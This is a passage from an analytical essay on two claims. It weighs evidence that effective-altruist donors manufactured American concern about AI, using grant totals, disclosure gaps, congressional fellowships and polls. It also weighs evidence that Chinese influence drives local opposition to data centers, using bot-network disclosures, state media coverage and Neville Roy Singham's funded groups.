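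The companies' sacrifices are more informative than their statements. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed training its next model by six weeks. Each week of delay gives competitors time to catch up, and a company that only wants to sound dangerous has little reason to allow that. Sharka could reply that Anthropic needed the time because its technology was failing. The evaluators now working inside the company are in a position to know the reason for the delay.

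## Is public concern the product of a philanthropic network?

David Sacks blames Americans' fear of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich donors, the nonprofits they fund and, Basu reports, some former Biden administration officials. In September 2026, he and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the latest alarm about AI was a coordinated "psyop". The Pentagon blamed a philosophy, using the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", according to Scribner (2026) in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*.

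In the first well-known version of the claim, critics accused the network of shielding AI companies from regulation, two years before Sacks accused it of regulating them too much. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) quotes the critics' fear that the fellows would divert Congress from "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms".

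In December 2023, Nirit Weiss-Blatt wrote in the Techdirt article *2023* that effective altruist organisations had spent half a billion dollars on "AI Existential Risk" since 2014. By November 2025 her total had passed $1 billion. Roytburg reports that she concluded the movement was "a top down one" rather than a grassroots one. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to Germany's liberal party, also writes that the debate about extinction "did not arise organically".

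After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?* (Welborn, 2026) reposted an editorial arguing that the panic "can't be organic", because in public relations "there are no accidents". The editorial also lists warnings by Stephen Hawking in 2014 and the novelist Frank Herbert in 1965, which weakens its case that the worry was newly invented.

### Who are the effective altruists?

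Effective altruism grew quickly in the 2010s, and its early causes included preventing malaria and improving the lives of farm animals. Some members became longtermists, who think protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority, and many of them turned their attention to AI. The movement lost a big donor and much of its reputation in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

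People disagree about who belongs to the network. Scribner notes that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei, who run Anthropic, has identified as an effective altruist, though *Time* found deep ties to the movement among the company's early staff and funders. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls the movement a dangerous cult and counts Dario Amodei among its very first members. Because an accuser can make the network look larger or smaller by changing the definition of membership, counting grants is a safer way to measure its size.

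### How much money is there?

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. These totals cover technical research, security and building up the field. Coefficient's description of them doesn't mention policy, although it also has an AI policy team in Washington.

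The best sources on other donors are two unofficial surveys, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* and *AI safety funder bulletin*. *AI safety funder bulletin* says that many of its numbers are guesses. The Future of Life Institute's figures come from its tax returns and audited accounts.

| Donor | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $46M | $168M | $351M | over $1B |
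| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Jaan Tallinn's money) | $30M | $13M | about $29M | $20–40M for all causes |
| Future of Life Institute (all spending) | $16M | $17M | $46M | unknown |
| Longview Philanthropy (advises large donors) | unknown | under $30M | over $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | none known | none known | $0 | $250M |

Coefficient's spending appears to have almost quadrupled between 2023 and 2024 only because the two figures come from different sources. The 2023 figure is from the overview, which put 2024 at $63.6 million, far below Coefficient's own total for that year. The two sources probably define AI safety differently, and the overview could count only grants that Open Philanthropy had published. For the Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that 86% of about $34 million went to AI.

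The Future of Life Institute's grant totals can overstate the size of its campaign. The institute recorded $372.7 million in grants for 2022, but InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* explains that most of Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift became an endowment, so the 2022 grants were probably in large part a transfer to a related foundation. The institute's *Financial Statements* show that it received $45.2 million in 2025, nearly all its income, from the Lightcone Foundation. The institute's executive director sits on Lightcone's board. Adding up every grant on these returns may count Buterin's money twice, once when the institute transferred it and again when it came back.

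By the bulletin's figures, Coefficient supplied more than 70% of the roughly $550 million that the listed funders gave in 2025. Weiss-Blatt is right that most of the money comes from very few people.

### What did the donors disclose?

Weiss-Blatt compiled her first total from the donors' own websites and public databases, so anyone can look up who received most of the money she counted.

Open Philanthropy says in *Our process for publishing grant pages* that it publishes "almost all" its grants but leaves some unpublished, for example to protect people under hostile governments. It also leaves out some grants to groups that work on "contentious political issues", because publicity could help their opponents. AI regulation is now such an issue, so readers can't assume that they see all the grants most relevant to Sacks's charge. The bulletin's compiler could not find out the total value of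 the unpublished AI safety grants.

The funding of the congressional fellowships is also only partly traceable. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs them, started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists about $30 million in grants to Horizon, based on tax filings. Nearly $12 million came directly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Almost $18 million came through organisations that manage donor-advised funds, such as National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, and the filings don't show whose money it was. It could also be Moskovitz's, or it could be from people with no interest in effective altruism.

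The Future of Life Institute discloses its finances, but not in a way a casual reader would follow. Its web page *Finances* lists $85,000 in 2024 income from "individual and new donors" and says the endowment covered the rest of its spending. Its tax return, on ProPublica's page *Future Of Life Institute*, shows $21.1 million in contributions that year. Both can be true if the endowment sits in another foundation, but a reader of the website alone would not learn that.

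Donors also pay for journalism. Coefficient gave the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism $816,000 in November 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* (2026). The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* complains that the centre pays reporters an average of more than $7,600 an article, and that this buys coverage of AI as a "slow-motion apocalypse". The average shows that the grants are generous, but not that they changed what reporters wrote. Testing that would require comparing the funded articles with the reporters' earlier work, or with the proposals that Tarbell turned down.

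### Donors who own part of the industry

Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI in March 2017, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The announcement itself disclosed that Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year the Amodeis and others founded Anthropic, and joined Anthropic himself in January 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Holden Karnofsky*.

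The grant's effect is harder to judge. Open Philanthropy wanted a role in how OpenAI handled safety and planned to check whether the partnership had made a concrete difference. One participant in an online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, wrote that it is "pretty tough" to establish what a board member has changed.

Two of the largest donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, also invested in Anthropic. Salon (2024) reports that Tallinn led the company's first big funding round, of $124 million, and put in $25 million himself. It asks why someone who fears the race to build advanced AI would fund one of the companies in it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Moskovitz was an early investor too.

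The bulletin lists speed limits for AI, veto committees and off-switches among the priorities of Tallinn's fund. All of these could cost Anthropic money, so they would be strange causes to fund if he mainly wanted to protect his shares. He may have invested partly to have some influence over a company he expected others to fund anyway, but he also profits if the race continues.

This conflict of interest is likely to grow. Torres expects Anthropic's sale of shares to bring effective altruism "billions and billions of dollars". Coefficient says it is preparing for a possible wave of new donors, but doesn't say where they will come from. By mid-2026, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced about $130 million in grants, some of them for AI safety and security. A growing share of the money for studying AI's dangers may soon depend on the value of AI companies.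 That would be a good reason for suspicion. However, such donors would probably soften criticism, because they lose money if the public turns against AI.

### Did concern grow with the grants?

If donors created the public's worry, it should have been rare before their money arrived, should have increased as they spent more, and should be greatest in the countries where they spent the money. Pollsters have data on all three points.

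In 2015, Monmouth University found that 44% of Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race. Elon Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million that January, but the institute's total income in 2014 was about $201,000, and Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI came two years later. Hollywood had already been making films about machines that kill people for decades. When Monmouth asked again in January 2023, shortly before the open letter calling for a pause, the share was 55%.

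The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said "more concerned" was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then rose to 52% by August 2023. The timing of that rise is the best polling evidence for Sacks. Between the last two of those polls, the Future of Life Institute published the letter calling for a pause, and the Center for AI Safety, one of Open Philanthropy's grantees, organised the statement on extinction. But many people also encountered a capable chatbot for the first time in that period, because ChatGPT had come out on 30 November 2022, and the polls can't separate the two causes.

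Coefficient's giving more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, yet Pew's figure went from 51% to 50%. This fits Sacks's theory badly, because if propaganda drives opinion, doubling it should usually have some visible effect. Still, the money might work slowly, or it might have already persuaded everyone it could.

Sacks says 83% of people in China and 39% in the United States think AI's benefits outweigh its harms, which matches a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos. When Ipsos asked the same question in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, the figures were 78% and 35%. The gap was therefore about as large before most of the grants as it was afterwards, and Americans had become slightly more positive. The Dutch were less positive than Americans in 2024, at 36%. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, 50% of both Italians and Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with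 16% of South Koreans, and Italy is not a centre of effective altruism. Ipsos reaches mostly urban, educated people in China, and some of them may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes, which weakens Sacks's use of the comparison as well as this one.

Most of the money Weiss-Blatt counted also went to a different problem from the ones people face at work or at home. She explicitly excluded spending on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation from her half-billion-dollar total. In a 2025 Pew survey, half of Americans expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 53% expected it to make them worse at thinking creatively. Given the Monmouth polls, though, Matthew Adelstein goes too far when he says people don't fear what the billionaires talk about.

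Donors try to reach the public. The Future of Life Institute spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications in 2025. Such spending can make a message better known, but the amount doesn't measure how many people changed their minds.

#### Experts without grants

Some experts worried about AI long before anyone would pay them to. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. Safety funding was still tiny when some machine learning researchers reported seeing some risk of extinction in the 2016 survey. Geoffrey Hinton made his money by selling a company to Google and working there, so he doesn't need grants.

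AI Impacts, the group behind that survey and its successors, has received grants from Open Philanthropy. The grants helped pay for the survey questions, which is a reason to read their wording carefully. But the grants didn't pay the hundreds of researchers who responded to give particular answers, and many of those researchers work in areas of machine learning that the donors don't fund.

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), which criticizes the focus on extinction, attributes donors' spending to the belief that superintelligence could dwarf every other problem. This order of events fits the evidence better than Sacks's. Moskovitz and Tallinn became worried before they gave money, though the money may have helped persuade others later.

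### Do grantees repeat what donors think?

People and groups that have received the network's money do not share a single message about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute took Open Philanthropy's money for years and now wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, while Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Roytburg that AI has "enormous potential" to speed up science and economic growth. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, recently received a $68 million grant renewal over three years. In 2025 three of its researchers left to found Mechanize, which aims to automate all work. Some of Horizon's fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments and burdensome regulation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

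Donors can, however, influence what gets written by choosing whom to fund, without telling grantees what to write. Coefficient says that when it thinks a new organisation should exist, it is "part of our jobs to help create it". It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to draw other mathematicians into AI safety. In this sense, Weiss-Blatt's phrase "top down" is a fair description.

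Some grantees also depend heavily on their main donor. In 2017 Open Philanthropy wrote that it often hesitated to provide too much of any organisation's income, and that it was less comfortable with its share of other AI grantees' income than with its share of OpenAI's. A researcher who expects to need another grant may avoid annoying the donor without being asked to, which would leave no emails for an investigator to find. The cases of open disagreement show that such caution isn't universal, but not how common it is.

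The donors have not always favoured the most alarming message. In *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA*, an online discussion, a commenter cites Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. She says many effective altruist institutions don't want to fund public campaigns for a pause because it could cost them influence. If she is right, the donors did shape the debate, but in this case by withholding money from the campaigners with the most alarming message.

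### Did the money set the agenda?

The case that donors have influence is much stronger in Washington than among the public. Members of Congress have few staff who understand AI, so whoever supplies the experts helps decide what questions get asked. In 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was leading the work on AI legislation, and each of his three main allies had an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow in their office. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing system for AI and whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

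All this was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay for fellows in Congress and federal agencies. But Tim Stretton, of the Project on Government Oversight, calls it a conflict of interest when fellows work on policies in which their funder has a stake. Horizon answers that it takes no policy positions, doesn't select fellows for their ideology and leaves their work entirely to the host office. The Examiner counted nine fellows who had worked for Republicans in Congress and six who had worked for Democrats, which is hard to reconcile with a plot by Biden's officials.

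The most interesting individual case is Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana. A Horizon fellow worked in his office while it was writing letters about Nvidia's dealings with China, and Banks later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. Many effective altruists support restrictions on chip exports, but so do many Republicans who care about national security. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had helped with the bill, though a draft with the fellow's comments would show it.

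The evidence about the RAND Corporation, a large research institute, is better. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, told colleagues in October that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". He was naming specific decisions, although heads of institutes tend to exaggerate their influence. President Biden signed his executive order on AI a few days after Matheny's remarks.

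Open Philanthropy was open about wanting this kind of influence. Its 2017 announcement lists the benefits it expected from working closely with a company like OpenAI, including "raising the general profile and legitimacy of work to reduce AI risk" and helping to shape policy discussions. By the time ChatGPT made AI a national subject, donors had spent years paying for institutes and training people. Those people had an open letter, a statement and soon a bill ready. The Naumann foundation's best example is California's SB 1047, which the political arm of the Center for AI Safety did co-sponsor. People worried about other effects of AI, such as its effect on wages, had nothing comparable. Without the donors, the risk of extinction would probably have come up in the Senate years later than it did.

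Donors influence most areas of policy. The Ford Foundation helped start the Natural Resources Defense Council in 1970, and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation later spent hundreds of millions of dollars on reducing smoking. On the other side, Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2022. That was more than the overview's estimate of what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023, though Coefficient's giving is now many times larger.

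This is a good reply to anyone who thinks having a donor is a scandal, but it doesn't answer the complaint that one couple provides most of a field's money and keeps some of its political grants secret. Coefficient could address much of the secrecy problem by publishing each withheld grant after the relevant law has passed or failed, when opponents could no longer use the information to stop it.

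## Is China behind opposition to data centers?

In May 2026 the commissioners of Box Elder County, Utah, approved the Stratos Project, a data center development on 40,000 acres, more than twice the area of Manhattan. Hundreds of people protested. Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian television personality and the project's lead investor, said on social media and Fox News that he had "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were "proxies for the Chinese government". *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) reports that he later said he had "no evidence", and that he now faces a defamation lawsuit.

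Others still make the claim. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum blamed foreign dark money that same month, and guests on the *All-In* podcast have blamed China. In June, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported that industry groups were tracking what they believed was a barrage of bot-driven posts from China, its proxies and other countries. TechNet, an association of technology executives, called the evidence "compelling". "We've tracked down Chinese money that's come into U.S. non-for-profits," Representative Jason Smith, the Missouri Republican who chairs the House Ways and Means Committee, said in NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*. He added that these groups organise the protests.

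China probably wants Americans to build fewer data centers, and people there have tried to encourage the opposition. This doesn't show that China pays for the protests or that they would be smaller without China's involvement.

### Requests to investigate

In April, Smith and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, asked the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to examine tax-exempt groups with ties to the Chinese Communist Party (House Ways and Means Committee, *Chairmen Smith, Moolenaar Call on IRS to Examine CCP-Linked Organizations*, 2026). Requests about data centers followed. ICNL, a centre for nonprofit law, lists most of them in its tracker, *Investigations of US Nonprofits*.

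| Date in 2026 | Who asked | What they wanted | Reports they relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Brett Guthrie and two other leaders of House Energy and Commerce | A briefing from the FBI and the president's science advisers by 18 June | Bitcoin Policy Institute, Power the Future |
| 10 June | Senator Tom Cotton | A Justice Department investigation | Bitcoin Policy Institute, *The New York Times* |
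| 21 July | Lance Gooden and five other House members | A Justice Department investigation | Bitcoin Policy Institute, OpenAI, Fox News, Americans for Public Trust |
| 10 September | House Science Committee | Records of foreign funders from the Sierra Club, 350.org and others | Bitcoin Policy Institute, American Energy Institute, Americans for Public Trust |
| 23 September | Smith and Moolenaar | An IRS investigation of groups "peddling disinformation campaigns" against data centers | Bitcoin Policy Institute, OpenAI |

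All five requests rely on the same report from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that argues for American leadership in computing, so the number of requests doesn't make the report more likely to be right. The institute has since listed the first two requests among the key findings in its *Anatomy of a Psy-op*, where a reader could easily mistake them for confirmation of its work.

The claims also grew stronger as politicians repeated them. In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator Cotton wrote that "various investigations have found" that the Chinese government is the "ultimate paymaster" of a network of American nonprofits. In the report he cites, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), the phrase "ultimate paymaster" comes from a Delhi police charge sheet in a case about an Indian news site. A charge sheet contains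 allegations that a court has yet to test. Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op* quotes the Energy and Commerce leaders as citing "evidence that strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns". But E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* reported that they pointed to funding relationships, similar messages and shared ideology.

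Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback* notes that Sam Lyman, who wrote the institute's report, used to be an adviser and chief speechwriter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent received the April request. Lyman's past job is a reason to look up the tax filings and published lists of grants that much of his report rests on, but it doesn't refute the report.

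### Fake accounts

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) contains the best evidence that anyone in China has tried to influence the debate. OpenAI banned a group of users who wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese and hid their location, because the company doesn't allow access from China. They posed as Americans from various backgrounds and asked for comments and cartoons that blamed data centers for rising electricity prices. They posted these on X next to links to genuine news stories.

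OpenAI thinks the users probably worked for a private Chinese company whose clients were provincial governments. The users also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad. That supports OpenAI's guess, because a spammer who only wanted clicks would have little reason to harass dissidents. Nobody outside OpenAI can check its reasoning fully, because the strongest clues are in private conversations with ChatGPT.

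The campaign seems to have failed. OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity". The company needs data centers and would benefit if the public took their opponents for Chinese agents, so this finding is easier to believe than a claim of success would have been. Moolenaar acknowledged the finding on the day the report came out, when he said that the posts received "no authentic engagement" in a statement reproduced in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026). In September he and Smith cited the same report when they asked the IRS to act.

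X made a similar disclosure on 27 August, saying its safety team had identified a suspected Chinese bot farm of 200,000 accounts. About 200 of them (0.1%) had posted in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy". X did not name these accounts, so outsiders could not check them. Walker (2026), in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, pointed out that X's owner, Elon Musk, depends on data centers for his AI business.

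Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, noticed an obscure hashtag, "capacityauction", in the screenshots X had published, and searched for it in a Clemson archive that keeps posts from suspended accounts. Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, reports that the search produced 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement, while X's announcement had 3.2 million views.

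"No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said, which goes a little further than his evidence. An account has no engagement if nobody likes, shares or answers its posts, but people may still have seen them. He also searched for only one hashtag on one platform. Around 140 of X's 200 accounts could have used other words, and some of them may have found an audience.

OpenAI's June report had already listed the hashtag as one that the banned users included in their posts. OpenAI and X therefore probably found parts of the same operation, and anyone who presents the two disclosures as separate Chinese campaigns is probably counting one campaign twice.

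### State media and spam

Alethea, which sells online threat monitoring, looked at far more material. Its *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) counts roughly 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June, or about four a day. *China Daily*, for example, ran the headline "AI boom sends electricity bills in US skyrocketing". Alethea also describes covert Russian operations and many AI-generated posts on Facebook and TikTok.

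Richards reviewed Alethea's examples and found that most repeated American journalism. Pro-Russian accounts had reposted thermal images of data centers that PBS first broadcast, and Chinese outlets had repeated reports by Reuters, the Brookings Institution and *The New York Times* on electricity bills. Richards distinguishes disinformation, which is false, from true information spread to do harm. Most of Alethea's examples are closer to the second kind, and many were for readers outside the United States. They also show that Chinese editors were following an argument that had already begun in the United States.

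The clearest fabrications Alethea found were about a data center in Hrazdan, Armenia. A Russian operation called Storm-1516 invented an earthquake warning and a story about inadequate power, and published them on sites that imitated TechCrunch and Gizmodo. This shows that Russian operators are willing to lie about data centers, but it is not evidence of why people in Utah or Indiana object to local ones.

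Spamming for profit is a simpler explanation for the Facebook material than state direction. Alethea traced groups with names like "Life in Oklahoma" to Bangladesh. 404 Media's *AI Grifters Are Making Anti-Data Center Slop With AI* found hundreds of such pages posting AI-made pictures, adapted to each state, of farmland with a slogan against data centers mown into it. Spammers earn money from attention, so they pick subjects that people already care about. The pages are probably more a result of public anger than a cause of it, although they may spread it further.

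Alethea is mostly careful, writing that foreign states "did not create this grievance" and telling Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact". But it also warns of "material disruption to infrastructure projects", which is hard to forecast without some idea of the impact.

Two Chinese academics with government roles, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, also spoke at an event on AI's dangers that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the Capitol on 29 April. The Bitcoin Policy Institute calls the event the culmination of an influence campaign. Both men spoke openly, under their own names. Sanders had introduced his bill for a national moratorium on new data centers a month earlier, so the event can't have prompted it.

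### European money

The largest figure in the debate comes from the conservative group Americans for Public Trust, which says six charities with foreign ties gave more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups. The Bitcoin Policy Institute says "a significant portion" of that money now goes to groups that drive the campaign against data centers, and Cotton repeated this claim to the Justice Department.

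The institute's own report contains a much smaller figure from the American Energy Institute, another advocacy group. That group counted 12 organisations that oppose data centers and found that foreign donors had given them a little over $39 million, about 2% of $2 billion. The $39 million is the total those donors gave the 12 organisations for any purpose. The two counts don't cover exactly the same donors, and the American Energy Institute may have missed some recipients, but the claim of "a significant portion" needs better evidence than this.

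The donors were mainly Swiss, British and Danish. The Bitcoin Policy Institute links them to China by noting that the Oak Foundation, founded by a British billionaire, has paid for environmental work on China's overseas building programme, including work by a Beijing group that works with the Chinese government. Those payments sent European money to China, so they aren't evidence that Chinese money is going to America.

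The institute's "cleanest single chain" starts with the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss, whose foundation gave $1,255,000 in 2024 to the educational arm of Americans for Financial Reform. In December 2025, Americans for Financial Reform and more than 230 other groups signed a letter asking for a national moratorium, and Sanders introduced his bill 107 days later. The institute takes this speed as a sign of coordination. The groups certainly coordinated in signing the letter, but they did so publicly, to get a politician to act, and the foundation had published its grant too. None of this shows that Wyss asked anyone to oppose data centers, and the letter would still have had more than 230 signatures without the group he funded.

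### Neville Roy Singham

Neville Roy Singham is a more serious case. He is an American who lives in Shanghai, supports socialist causes and once consulted for the Chinese technology company Huawei. Entities he controlled sent about $278 million to six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023, according to a Fox News review of tax filings that the Bitcoin Policy Institute cites. The nonprofits include the think tank Tricontinental, a New York organisation called the People's Forum and the anti-war group CodePink, which his wife, Jodie Evans, co-founded.

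*The New York Times* investigated the network in 2023 and reported that its groups shared staff and offices and often repeated the Chinese government's positions. Tricontinental has attacked American limits on chip exports since 2021. In January 2026 CodePink criticised two of Meta's data centers by name and linked its campaign to a "new Cold War on China".

Some of the money took a route that obscured its source. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Chairman Smith Reasserts Demands for CCP-Linked Non-Profits to Comply with Committee Oversight* (2026) describes more than $20 million that reached one group through shell companies and donor-advised funds. But the People's Forum had publicly named Singham as a donor in 2021, calling him "a Marxist comrade".

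Nobody has shown that any of this money came from China. Singham could have given it without Chinese funding, since he sold his software company, Thoughtworks, in 2017 for a reported $785 million, far more than he is known to have given away. When Smith says he has found "Chinese money", he may mean only that it came from a man who lives in China.

To find out more, Smith's committee subpoenaed Tricontinental, the People's Forum and the media outlet BreakThrough News on 21 July for records of foreign contributions and of their communications with Singham. The groups had raised legal objections, which the committee rejected. On 13 October it sent letters that ICNL reads as a threat to question their staff under oath. Citing anonymous sources, Nomani (2026) reported in the Fox News article *DOJ launches grand jury probe into Marxist mogul Neville Roy Singham's funding* that a federal grand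 jury in Manhattan was also investigating Singham for alleged financial crimes. The alleged crimes concern how he moved money, not what his groups said about data centers.

#### The party at the town meetings

The network is most clearly involved in local disputes through the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small Marxist party that Lyman calls the network's political arm. Masley describes the connection as an overlap in leadership between the party and groups that Singham funds. By the Bitcoin Policy Institute's count, the party took part in 21 campaigns against data centers in 14 states. Ten of them ended in a local moratorium, one in a permanent ban and four with a project rejected or withdrawn. The institute estimates that the campaigns delayed, shrank or blocked projects worth about $23.6 billion.

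These campaigns are real, and organisers can influence a council by collecting signatures and filling its chamber. In Prince George's County, Maryland, the party's petition gathered more than 20,000 signatures before the county paused permits. But the $23.6 billion figure is the combined full value of all projects with a published price where the institute judged the party a "critical mobilizer". More than half of that is one $12 billion campus in DeForest, Wisconsin, which other residents also opposed.

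The results suggest that the party usually took the popular side in disputes it hadn't started. City councils in Tucson and Chandler, Arizona, rejected data center projects 7–0. In Monterey Park, California, where the party was one of six partners in a coalition, about 86% of voters supported a permanent ban. The party won roughly 0.1% of the national presidential vote in 2024.

Much of the opposition also succeeded without the party. At least 54 towns and counties had passed moratoriums by May 2026, so the party's ten are less than a fifth of the total. The Energy and Commerce leaders cited an estimate that opponents have delayed or obstructed $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone. Virginia isn't among the nine states where the institute credits the party with its successes.

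### Would Americans object anyway?

Heatmap's polls found an even split on data centers in August 2025, but 71% against and 21% in favour by May 2026. In University of Pennsylvania surveys, opposition rose from 49% in February–March 2026 to 61% in early August. Gallup's March poll found that 71% opposed a local data center, including majorities of both parties (75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans), as Roth (2026) points out in *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms*. Gallup's figure was 22 points higher than Pennsylvania's at about the same time, presumably because they asked in different ways, so only polls by the same organisation are a good guide to the trend.

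The growth in opposition doesn't fit the timing of the fake accounts' posts well. The posts Linvill found appeared in January, and opposition kept growing between the two Pennsylvania surveys, after those posts had stopped. Chinese state media continued their coverage for longer, but they were repeating stories from American newspapers, which also continued theirs.

People have ordinary reasons to object to data centers, including higher electricity bills. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand peaks. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year that began in June 2024 to $333.44 for 2027–28. That was the maximum allowed, and PJM still fell short of its target for reliable supply. Customers pay these costs through their bills. Data centers aren't the only cause of the increase. The Chinese accounts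 were posting about the 2027–28 auction, and the news stories they linked to were true.

People also worry about water, sometimes more than the facts justify. The Washington Examiner's *Foreign influence operations are fueling the anti-data center movement* blames China for much of the opposition, but its best example of misinformation is an honest mistake by the American journalist Karen Hao. Her book overstated a data center's water use about a thousandfold because of a unit error, which Masley found and Hao corrected.

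Opponents also object to how much land data centers take up and to not being consulted. Opponents of the Stratos Project complained that the county had rushed it through without proper consultation. Utah's Senate president, a Republican, asked the developers to make it much smaller, and O'Leary agreed to roughly halve its footprint. Guthrie, who wants the FBI to look into China, faces the same complaints in his solidly Republican Kentucky district, where local officials have resisted data centers, according to *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home* (Davidson and Portuondo, 2026). Americans often object to living near large industrial sites. Gallup found that 53% would oppose a nuclear power plant in their area, and hardly anyone attributes that opposition to China.

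In Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, support for building new ones fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in April 2026. Virginians can judge data centers from their own experience, without relying on Chinese state media.

Smith and Moolenaar partly concede the point. Their description of China's actions, quoted in the headline of Nomani and Mizell (2026), *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race*, implies that China is adding to opposition that already existed.

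### Why China is still worth watching

The case for concern is stronger than O'Leary made it seem. In 2022 China used a network of fake accounts, posing as worried Texans, to attack the Australian company Lynas over a rare earths plant it planned to build in Texas. The network then attacked two other companies that threatened China's hold on the market. OpenAI cites research on that campaign by the security company Mandiant and an Australian institute. China might well do the same to protect another strategic industry. It also has a clear motive, since it pays up to half the energy costs of its own data centers while its English-language media complain about American ones. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), from a national security think tank, calls data centers "a ripe topic for foreign interference".

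The operations that investigators have caught may also be the clumsy ones. OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models, and it says China's strategy for covert online work emphasises Chinese models that run on local computers. A competent team using one would leave nothing for OpenAI to find. The banned users had also asked ChatGPT to help edit a work report about Facebook, which covered believable everyday personas, groups, paid advertisements and spare accounts in case Facebook closed the first ones. Linvill's search covered only X, so it can't show whether they carried out any of this.

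A foreign government could influence data center projects without changing the minds of 100 million people. A county commission of three or five members can approve or reject a project worth billions, often after a hearing that a few hundred people attend. A few well-organised groups could affect that decision without causing a detectable change in national polls.

These are good reasons to keep looking and to ask platforms and political groups to be more open, but they add no evidence about the existing opposition. A successful hidden campaign is so far only a possibility, while anyone can see the bills and the building sites.

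### How far does the evidence go?

Measured against the five links of a hidden-funding claim, the four kinds of foreign activity get this far:

| Activity | Payment from China | Concealment | Direction by China | Reach | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | Likely, through a contractor | Yes | Likely | Almost none found | None found |
| Chinese state media | Yes | No | Yes | Not measured | Not measured |
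| Singham's groups and the allied party | Not shown; the known money is Singham's | Partly | Not shown | Yes, at local meetings | Possible in some towns |
| European foundations | None shown | Partly | Not shown | Yes | Not shown |

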